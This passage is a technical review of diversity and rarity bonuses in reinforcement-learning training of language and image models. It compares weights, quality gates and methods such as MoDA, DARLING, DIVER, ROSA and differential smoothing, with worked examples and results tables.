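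The size of the bonus is a likely explanation for the drops. If five of six attempts are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.45. A right answer with a novelty of 0.2 gains an extra 0.2 at a weight of 1, but 1.0 at a weight of 5, which is more than twice the 0.45 it gets for being right. The training also had no drift penalty to limit the resulting changes. Each weight had only one reported result, but drops this large across six benchmarks are unlikely to be chance.

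In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a diversity signal only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. Their method, SC-GRPO, has no clusters or visit counts. It picks one failed attempt at random, shows it to the model as an example, and measures how much the example changes the model's word-by-word predictions for each of the other attempts. Attempts with larger changes get positive advantages, and the rest get negative ones.

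Qwen3-8B was trained on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with half of each problem's tests used for training and the other half for evaluation. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned these problems, not how well it handles new ones.

| Version | Average success rate | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 39.59 | 43.51 |
| SC-GRPO without the diversity signal | 41.41 | 45.80 |
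| Weight 0.1 | 43.22 | 48.85 |
| Weight 0.2 | 40.74 | 45.80 |

A weight of 0.1 helped, while a weight of 0.2 lowered the average slightly and left pass@8 the same as without the signal. Shan and colleagues conclude that the larger weight makes the signal compete with the task reward. These groups contain no right answer, so the competition must come from groups for other problems, which update the same model. The most unusual failure can receive an advantage of at most about 0.25 at a weight of 0.1 and about 0.5 at 0.2, which is comparable to the credit for a correct answer on an easy problem. But the pass@8 scores are consistent with a test of 131 problems, so the gap between the two weights would be only four problems, and the paper reports one result for each weight.

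Motwani and colleagues tested only one nonzero weight. They added Tuyls and colleagues' elliptical bonus to their story-writing method, rescaled it to a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and multiplied it by 0.1. The two win rates are against the untrained model:

| Test | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench win rate | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Creative Writing win rate | 69.3% | 48.9% |
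| LechMazur writing score | 80.9 | 82.2 |

This bonus lowered both win rates and raised only the third score, although the paper describes its added bonuses as sometimes bringing strong gains. To help show how much of this could be noise, we can compare it with runs without the bonus, in which the researchers introduced the 13 criteria in three random orders. Win rates in those runs ranged from 73.9 to 81.0 percent on FictionBench and from 51.4 to 72.1 percent on Creative Writing. The result with the bonus is far below the range on FictionBench but only just below it on Creative Writing, so the harm is clearer on FictionBench.

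A weight of 0.1 gave the bonus a sizable effect in this setting. A story's task reward is the share of the other seven stories it beats, averaged over the criteria. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently on one criterion, the task rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.1 for the bonus. A story very different from the other seven could gain 0.26 from the bonus, almost as much as it would from beating two more of them.

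Most of the remaining sweeps show that the weight matters, but the best value differs between them. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) tracks reward and diversity while training an image generator. Very large weights slowed improvement in the main reward, and very small ones preserved too little diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) found that an added bonus was highly sensitive to its weight at values of 1, 10 and 100. ExPPO's mathematics score peaked at a weight of 0.2, and Prism's test score peaked at 5.

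### Why weights cannot be compared across papers

These numbers have no common unit. The table lists the weight that each team used or found best:

| Method | What the weight applies to | Outputs that can receive the bonus | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuyls and colleagues | Elliptical bonus, added to the reward | All, unless the whole group is wrong | 0.01 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Rescaled elliptical bonus, added to the reward | All | 0.1 |
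| Shan and colleagues | Rescaled difference from a failed attempt, used as the advantage | Only groups where every attempt fails | 0.1 |
| Hu, Jia and colleagues | Novelty, added to the advantage | Correct answers | 1 |
| Mishra | Rarity, multiplying the reward | Questions of suitable difficulty | 5 |

The first two rows use the same novelty formula, but the effects of their weights differ by far more than a factor of ten. In the earlier example with five embeddings, the elliptical bonuses ranged from 0.22 to 0.43. With a weight of 0.01, the largest and smallest bonuses differ by 0.002 in reward. If the program first rescales the bonuses to a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 0.1 makes that difference 0.26, about 120 times as large.

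Multiplying quality by the bonus also gives a different balance from adding the two. In the two-cluster example, with a reward of quality × (1 + λ × bonus) and a weight of λ = 4, the poorer cluster gets 28.5 percent of the samples, compared with 43 percent when the bonus is added. Its share is smaller because its lower quality also reduces its bonus, and even an unlimited weight would raise it only to 37 percent.

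The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the task reward, the strength of any drift penalty, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Reporting how much of a typical advantage comes from the bonus, along with coverage and quality at each weight, would be more informative than reporting the weight alone.

### Ways to avoid a fixed weight

The simplest alternative is to lower the weight during training. If λ falls steadily from 4 to 0 in the two-cluster example, the balance still gives the poorer cluster some samples until training is 88 percent complete, when λ drops below 0.46. After that, the policy moves entirely to the better cluster. A schedule that ends at zero can therefore help a policy find good outputs, but it does not keep those outputs varied. To keep them varied, the final weight must be high enough to maintain the desired split.

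In *Never Give Up* (2020), Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues trained one game-playing network to act as a family of policies, each with a different bonus weight. The policies with high weights explored, and their experience also helped to train a policy with a weight of zero, which pursued only the game's score.

Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues introduced later that year, added a bandit algorithm that favors policies with high recent game scores while still trying the others. The bandit can therefore select a low bonus weight for games that need little exploration and a high weight for harder ones. Agent57 was the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark. A bandit for a language model would need a different measure of success, because one that used only the average task reward would tend to pick the least varied policy that scored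 well.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, instead set a condition on the task reward. Their program compares a policy trained with the bonus to one trained on the task reward alone. It reduces the bonus's influence if the policy with the bonus earns less task reward, and can increase that influence if the bonus is helping.

In the two-cluster example, requiring the same quality as a policy without a bonus would rule out all samples from the poorer cluster. A condition that permits a stated loss of quality is more useful for preserving variety. For example, requiring a mean quality of at least 0.9 allows up to 25 percent of samples to come from the poorer cluster and corresponds to a weight of about 1.04. The designer still has to choose a number, but a minimum quality is easier to understand than a weight and means the same thing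 on every problem.

### The case for starting from uncertainty about the reward

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue against diversity bonuses altogether, because a bonus can make a less accurate policy score higher than a more accurate one. They propose that variety should instead come from uncertainty about what the user wants. If a request has two good answers and the user may prefer either, it makes sense to offer both.

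An alternative, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), replaces the single reward with several possible reward functions, each with a probability. Its main version samples several outputs, finds the best score under each reward function, and averages these best scores. A set of outputs does well if it contains something good for each possible preference.

Suppose answers A and B are right and C is wrong. ROSA represents this with two equally likely reward functions, one that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. The table compares it with two diversity bonuses, where "difference" is the chance that another sample gives a different answer:

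| Policy | Right answers | Reward × difference | Reward + 0.75 × difference | ROSA, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% A, 20% C | 80% | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | 80% | 0.48 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 100% | 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.75 |

Both bonuses give the policy in the second row a higher score than the one that always answers A, even though the only variety it adds is wrong answers. ROSA does not, because no reward function accepts C, so moving probability from a right answer to C always lowers the score.

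GX-Chen and colleagues also find that the effect of an added bonus is extremely sensitive to its weight. In this example, any weight above 0.5 can make some mix of A and C outrank always answering A. The top-ranked policy is still the even split between A and B up to a weight of 1, but above that it includes C, which makes up a quarter of its answers at a weight of 4. The researchers acknowledge that some diversity bonuses preserve an optimum with the highest possible reward. In those cases, they object to how the bonus ranks the policies below it.

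Defenders of bonuses can reply that ordinary training does not directly follow this ranking, because the usual update treats each rollout's bonus as fixed and ignores how a change in the policy would alter the bonuses of other rollouts. Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer A and one answers C. With an added bonus weighted at 0.75, each A gets a reward of 1.11 and C gets 0.75, so the update makes C less likely. If the bonus is multiplied instead, C gets 0. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a flaw to ignore the effect on other rollouts' bonuses, because doing so biases the gradient estimate, but in this case it prevents the error they describe.

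ROSA can also rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. In the table, it ranks the 40–40–20 policy, which is wrong a fifth of the time, above the policy that always answers A. This is reasonable if users differ over A and B, but GX-Chen and colleagues criticize bonuses partly for trading accuracy for variety. The stronger argument for ROSA is that it gives no credit for variety among wrong answers.

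ROSA also requires someone to decide which answers count as different, because someone has to supply its set of reward functions, just as a rarity bonus needs clusters. Supplying them is easy when the alternatives are known in advance, such as short and long explanations. It is much harder when the alternatives are methods of proof that nobody has listed, whereas a clustering program can at least group whatever the policy produces. GX-Chen and colleagues note that both approaches need information beyond the original reward.

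The number of samples can also act like a bonus weight. If users prefer A with 80 percent probability and B with 20 percent, the best ROSA policy for two samples answers A 80 percent of the time. For eight samples, it answers A only 55 percent of the time, because a set of eight will almost certainly contain an A and gains more from including a B. When all preferences are equally likely, the number of samples does not change the best policy, but it does affect learning. In the main version, an output gets credit only if it scores higher than every other output in the set under some reward function. If a group of eight contains five As, one B and two Cs, only the B gets credit. If every right answer appears at least twice, no output gets credit. A smoother version of the formula avoids this problem.

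ROSA has a clear advantage when the possible rewards conflict. In a small experiment, one reward function favored odd numbers whenever the other favored even ones, so their average was zero. A policy trained on that average learned nothing, and multiplying the average by a diversity bonus did not help because the product was still zero. ROSA learned to produce both odd and even numbers.

The researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each accepting correct solutions in a different length range. ROSA was as accurate as ordinary training and produced solutions in all four ranges, while those from ordinary training were mostly in one. In another test, the rewards came from eight judges, some of which had the wrong answer. ROSA was more accurate than ordinary training and than methods that discount answers the judges disagree on. Neither of these tests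 on a full-size language model included a diversity bonus, so they do not show whether ROSA would do better than a bonus with a well-chosen weight.

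## When does a rarity reward make outputs worse, and what prevents it?

A rarity reward makes outputs worse when a policy can earn it more easily by producing unusual outputs than by doing the task well. This has happened when researchers rewarded difference without testing quality, gave a bonus on problems the model could rarely solve, or encouraged variety among wrong answers. Giving the bonus only to outputs that passed a quality check prevented most of the damage. But this requires a reliable test of quality, and it leaves the bonus with almost no effect on the hardest problems, where a model most needs new methods.

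### Rewarding difference alone

The most complete collapse appears in *Forty Shades of Blue*, which introduced a method called MoDA in September 2026. MoDA doesn't count clusters. It rewards a response for its distance from the nearest other response to the same prompt, which creates a similar incentive to be unusual. The program runs one model six times on each prompt, each time with a different short instruction such as "You are role 3". It then embeds the six responses and calculates for each one

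distance = (1 − cosine similarity to the nearest other response) / 2

If two responses are identical, both get zero, however different the other four are. After training, a user can include the role instructions to get six varied responses, or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the reward. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over seven tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, with and without the role instructions. The last column is the average cosine distance between responses to the same open-ended prompt when the model has a role.

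| Reward used in training | Accuracy without roles (%) | Accuracy with roles (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Difference only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality plus difference, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality plus difference, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality plus difference, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
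| MoDA: weight 100 with a quality gate | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

Random guessing would score roughly 20 percent, because five of the seven tests offer a fixed set of choices, so models that scored 5 to 11 percent had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The same failure explains their high distances. Six answers to one question are normally similar because they share a subject, but a distance near 1 means that their embeddings have almost nothing in common. Like the agent in front of a noisy television, the policy had found novelty that had nothing to do with the task.

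The damage barely shows in the column without roles. All the training responses had a role instruction, so the policy learned to produce bad outputs mainly when given one. Testing it only without role instructions would have missed the collapse.

Without a gate, the effect of the added bonus depended on its weight. A weight of 1 did no harm and coincided with higher accuracy, while a weight of 10 did severe damage.

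### How MoDA's gate works

Before training, the starting model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, scores them. These scores set a separate threshold for each prompt:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 3.5. A new response that scores 3 gets no reward for being different, while one that scores 4 gets it in full, even though the starting model's average was 5. The complete reward is

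quality reward + 100 × gate × distance + penalties

where the gate is 1 for a response that reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The quality reward rises with the score but levels off well above the threshold, so that it can't grow without limit.

With a weight of 100, being different matters more than quality once a response passes the gate. Suppose the quality reward runs from −1 to 1. A response that barely passes, at a distance of 0.05, gets a total of 5, while an excellent response at a distance of 0.03 gets at most 4.

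The penalties discourage superficial ways of being different. They apply to responses longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), responses in a different language from the prompt, faulty formatting, and mentions of the role number. The language penalty was necessary in some cases because without it the model mixed languages and quality fell. With GLM-4-9B, the researchers had to raise the penalty's weight at least a hundredfold. DARLING's simpler word-sequence reward had also led to language mixing in mathematics.

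With the gate in place, a weight of 100 no longer destroyed accuracy, and the average distance still rose well above the untrained model's. The size of that rise is less certain, because the paper's main results list a distance of 0.482 for MoDA, nearly twice the figure in the table. The main model trained for four passes over the data and the comparison versions for two, which could explain the difference, but the paper reports the same accuracy of 73.2 percent in both places.

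The gain in accuracy over the untrained model is also less impressive than it looks. More than four-fifths of it comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the untrained model scored 22.2 percent when it had to answer immediately and 64.9 percent when it could reason first, so training may have taught it mainly to answer in the expected form.

### Quality lost behind the gate

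The gate did not protect quality everywhere. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled, so that it wrote out its reasoning before each answer. They then scored its final answers on creative prompts from NoveltyBench, on scientific hypotheses, and on ideas for research papers:

| Measure | Untrained | MoDA | Untrained, thinking | MoDA, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench distance | 0.224 | 0.470 | 0.258 | 0.800 |
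| NoveltyBench quality | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Hypothesis quality | 4.03 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Research-idea quality | 4.25 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

With thinking enabled, NoveltyBench quality fell by almost a third as distance tripled. The low threshold and large weight are a plausible cause, because a response that barely passes the gate gains far more from being different than from being better. The quality of hypotheses and research ideas fell slightly in both settings.

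MoDA's main comparison doesn't show these losses. It plots the diversity of responses written with role instructions against the accuracy of answers written without them, so it can't show that any one set of responses was both varied and good.

One of the paper's examples shows that a more varied set of answers can include a doubtful one. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles produced about five new titles between them, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire*, a recent detective novel that may not fit the request. Four of the six titles contain the word "night" or "midnight".

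### A rival's test of DARLING

The MoDA researchers also retrained DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score and has no gate. They trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on two sets of prompts, one of their own and one that followed DARLING's original recipe.

| Measure | Untrained | DARLING, new prompts | DARLING, original recipe | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 84.5 | 63.5 | 77.9 | 86.7 |
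| Average of seven tests (%) | 62.9 | 57.9 | 62.7 | 73.2 |
| Research-idea quality | 4.25 | 2.33 | 4.03 | 3.96 |
| Research-idea distance | 0.155 | 0.541 | 0.192 | 0.176 |
| NoveltyBench quality | 4.58 | 5.24 | 4.00 | 5.47 |

On the new prompts, DARLING produced research ideas that were much more varied but much worse. Multiplying quality by diversity can cause this when quality is scored on a scale. Suppose a good response has a quality of 0.9 but differs from only one of the other seven responses. Its diversity score is 1/7, so its reward is about 0.13. A poor response with a quality of 0.3 that differs from all seven gets a higher reward, 0.3. This can't happen with a verifier that gives wrong answers zero, because their reward is zero however different they are.

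This result deserves less weight than a neutral test because the MoDA researchers were rerunning a competing method. They had a reason to tune their own method more carefully, and they chose the model and the prompts. With DARLING's original recipe, GSM8K performance fell only about a third as much, and research ideas lost little quality. The comparison also lacked a control trained on the same prompts with DARLING's quality score alone, so some of the loss may come from the training data or the scoring model.

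*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the paper that introduced DARLING, reports the opposite result. Variety and quality rose together on Llama models, and a creative writing rating was 905 with DARLING, compared with 659 with GRPO. Both sets of results can be true, because the paper evaluated its chat models on writing and general helpfulness, and those scores could improve while arithmetic got worse.

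On this task, a rise in distance may partly reflect a fall in quality, because weak ideas can be far apart when they are off topic. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B's research ideas had a distance of 0.514 and a quality of 2.62, close to DARLING's figures on the new prompts.

### When the bonus is easier to earn than a right answer

Using a verifier avoids much of this trouble, but on hard problems the model may still learn to pursue the diversity bonus instead of correctness, because right answers are rare and different ones are always easy to produce. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, a method designed with this risk in mind.

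DIVER gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adds a diversity bonus. One version of the bonus measures how much a rollout's wording differs from the rest of its group. Another measures the share of a rollout's formulas that appear in no other rollout, so a solution with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. If a policy solves a problem once in 50 attempts, its average task reward is 0.02 per attempt. If every attempt could receive a diversity score of 0.4, a bonus weight of only 0.1 would add 0.04 per attempt, twice the average task reward.

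The researchers limit the bonus by capping its size, lowering its weight as training goes on, and giving it only to correct answers. To test the last rule, they also trained versions that gave the bonus to all answers or only to wrong ones. In both cases, test accuracy fell severely and responses became far longer, because long solutions received larger bonuses. A length penalty stopped most of the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. The excess length was therefore a symptom of the incentive to be different for its own sake, which the penalty did not remove.

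DIVER outperformed a variant of GRPO when only correct answers could earn the bonus. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 40.7 to 42.3 with the wording measure and 43.0 with the formula measure. Its average on three tests outside mathematics rose from 55.2 to 58.4 with the wording measure and 56.5 with the formula measure. The ablation supports limiting the bonus to correct answers, but it doesn't separate the effects of the cap and the falling weight.

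The bonus can change which policies are best, despite a proof in the paper that it cannot. If the proof held in practice, a correct-only rule would be unnecessary. The proof treats the bonus as a series of small changes in diversity, one per word, that add up to the diversity of the finished answer. But finished answers differ in diversity, so the total can change their order. At a weight of 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 would get 1.8, and a right answer with a diversity of 0.2 would get 1.4. The versions that gave the bonus to wrong answers failed, which is further evidence that its design does not make it harmless.

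Lowering the bonus's weight also has no effect on groups where every answer is correct, because GRPO cancels any nonzero weight. The policy can still learn to vary its wording in those groups for no purpose.

### Variety among wrong answers

Rewards for entropy fail in a related way, and a short formula shows why. Jin and colleagues split a policy's entropy on one problem into separate parts, where p is its chance of being right:

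total entropy = entropy of success or failure + p × entropy among right answers + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong answers

Here is the breakdown, in bits, for the two policies from the beginning of this reference, which are each right half the time:

| Part | Right answers split 49–1, wrong 25–25 | Right answers split 25–25, wrong 49–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Among right answers | 0.07 | 0.50 |
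| Among wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The formula also shows where the incentive is worst. If a policy is right 10 percent of the time on a hard problem, one bit of entropy among its wrong answers adds nine times as much to the total as one bit among its right answers. On an easy problem, the trouble comes from the first term, which is 0.29 bits for a policy that is right 95 percent of the time and would rise to 1 bit if the policy were right only half the time. An entropy reward therefore encourages a policy to make more kinds of mistakes on hard problems and to be wrong more often on easy ones. The same applies to an ungated reward for spreading answers over clusters, provided each cluster contains only right or only wrong answers.

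On the coin problems, an entropy reward almost eliminated right answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The model solved only one of 64 problems in 128 attempts each, but solved all 64 when trained with plain GRPO. However, when Jin and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini to predict what programs do, an entropy reward raised the share of problems solved from 85.9 to 86.5 percent and preserved more of the model's ability in other subjects.

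Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, offer a reason why the effect varies so much. They counted the different correct solutions to four kinds of problem and measured how an entropy reward changed pass@8. Countdown-3 is a version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
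|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Extra variety is more likely to produce a correct solution when a task has many of them. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four tasks, which differ in more than the number of solutions.

### Different rules for right and wrong answers

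Gai and colleagues conclude that a program should encourage variety only among right answers. Their method, differential smoothing, changes the advantage A according to the rollout's probability π:

- right answer: A − γ₁ × log π
- wrong answer: A + γ₂ × log π

The logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability falls, so unlikely right answers gain the most and unlikely wrong answers lose the most. For Countdown, the paper sets γ₁, which applies to right answers, to 0.03 and γ₂, which applies to wrong answers, to 0.01. A rollout with a log-probability of −10 therefore gains 0.3 if it is right and loses 0.1 if it is wrong, while a rollout with a log-probability of −30 gains 0.9 or loses 0.3. Long rollouts usually have lower probabilities, so the formula also favors long right answers over short ones.

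On Countdown, differential smoothing raised pass@k by about 4 percent at every k tested. Across several models and five mathematics tests, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percent and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 percent. The researchers also compared trained models with their starting model at very large numbers of attempts. The table shows the change in pass@k:

| Attempts | 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
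|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Differential smoothing | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

Unlike differential smoothing, GRPO eventually fell behind the starting model. Between 16 and 128 attempts, however, GRPO was slightly ahead of differential smoothing.

Differential smoothing increases the penalty for rare mistakes, which conflicts with two methods described earlier. ExPPO softens that penalty, and MEDS penalizes common mistakes most. These methods rest on different assumptions about whether a rare mistake is usually an early attempt at an approach that could work or just noise. On Countdown, adjusting rewards for both right and wrong answers worked better than adjusting them for only one kind, which suggests that discouraging rare mistakes helped there. That may not hold for problems where a new approach takes many failures to master.

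As written, the formula still applies when every answer in a group is wrong. The most likely mistake then gets the smallest penalty, so in a simple model with a separate probability for each answer, the policy shifts toward the mistake it already makes most often.

### Caps and one-sided bonuses

Another safeguard ties the size of the bonus to the task reward. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a rollout for its average surprise, which they adopted after hash codes like those for Atari screens put most solutions in a few neighboring groups. Their reward is

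r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × surprise)

Here r is the task reward, ω is a weight that changes during training, α scales the surprise, and the constant κ sets the cap. If κ is 3 and ω is 1, a right answer scored +1 can rise to at most 1.33, and a wrong answer scored −1 to at most −0.67. No wrong answer can end up with a positive reward. If wrong answers score 0, their cap is also 0, so only right answers can receive a bonus.

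A cap on the rarity reward prevents a wrong answer from outranking a right one. But GRPO compares rewards within a group, so if a group has no right answer, the most surprising wrong answer still gets a positive advantage. The cap can also be so tight that every rollout in a group reaches it. They then all get the same rarity reward, which cancels out in the comparison.

Dai and colleagues found that the cap was not enough unless the bonus weight also fell during training. Qwen3-4B averaged 48.2 percent on four mathematics tests both with plain GRPO and with a constant bonus weight. It averaged 50.6 percent when the weight stayed high early on and then dropped sharply. With a constant weight, pass@16 was lower than with plain GRPO on both AIME tests, by about one problem in 30 on each.

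*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive. A bad image therefore keeps its full penalty, however unusual it is. The researchers describe this as amplifying good, unusual images. But their diversity scores imply typical distances of only about 0.2, so the printed formula mostly shrinks the credit for good images, and shrinks it most for those that resemble another in the group.

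In a test of whether images followed complex instructions, adding this rule raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95, above the untrained model's 21.84. Accuracy stayed at 95 percent, and predicted human preference rose from 8.61 to 9.27. This is good evidence that outputs can become more varied without getting worse when only good outputs can benefit from being rare.

The rules differ most in what they do with mistakes. The table applies each formula to answers that are simply right or wrong:

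| Rule | Rare right answer | Rare wrong answer | Group with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | Bonus | No bonus | No update |
| CDE, wrong answers scored −1 | Capped bonus | Smaller penalty | Favors the most surprising mistake |
| GARDO | Keeps more of its credit | Full penalty | No update |
| Differential smoothing | Extra credit | Extra penalty | Favors the most likely mistake |

### What a quality gate cannot fix

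A quality gate doesn't filter out flaws that its reward model scores highly. MoDA's reward model gives higher scores to long-winded answers, so GLM-4-9B learned to open its responses with needless preambles. Its NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.14 before training to about 2.7. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.3, so they accounted for less than half of the loss.

He et al. show the same problem in images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with plain GRPO to write legible text in its pictures. The legibility score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but predicted human preference fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and diversity also fell. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. A gate based on legibility would have passed them all, and a diversity bonus would then have rewarded pictures that looked bad in different ways.

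One remedy is to rank each image against the rest of its batch on the training score and on two unrelated quality scores. An image that beats 90 percent of the batch for legibility but only 30 percent on the other scores is suspicious. The program penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model only on the most suspicious images, about a tenth of the total. Together with the diversity rule, this kept legibility at 0.92 and human preference at 9.75. The method helps only if the scores have different weaknesses, since a flaw they all share produces no disagreement.

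A gate can also reject good work because it is unfamiliar. Reward models are trained on examples of what people liked, and He and colleagues note that they are accurate only for outputs similar to those examples. In the earlier example with a threshold of 3.5, suppose people would rate an experimental story at 5, but the reward model gives it 3 because the training examples included nothing similar. The story then loses its whole diversity reward, while a conventional story of the same quality keeps its reward. Prism's gate carries a similar risk, because a sound question on a new topic fails if the solver's answers to it don't agree. The results for MoDA and GARDO don't show how often such mistakes happen. People could measure this by rating a sample of the outputs a gate rejects.

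A gate also doesn't check whether an output is actually rare, so a common correct answer still gets the bonus if a clustering error separates it from similar answers.

Under GRPO, a bonus for right answers has no effect unless a group contains at least two of them, and this remaining limit is the hardest to avoid. If one rollout in eight is right and the others score 0, the right one's advantage is +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. On a problem that the policy solves 10 percent of the time, 19 percent of groups of eight contain at least two right answers. At a success rate of 1 percent, about three groups in a thousand do.

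Larger groups help but take more compute. Giving partial credit for progress would also help, if there were a reliable way to judge progress. Another option is to reward variety among failures, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found it harmful, as did Tuyls and colleagues, whereas Shan and colleagues got better results from a small diversity signal in groups where every attempt had failed.
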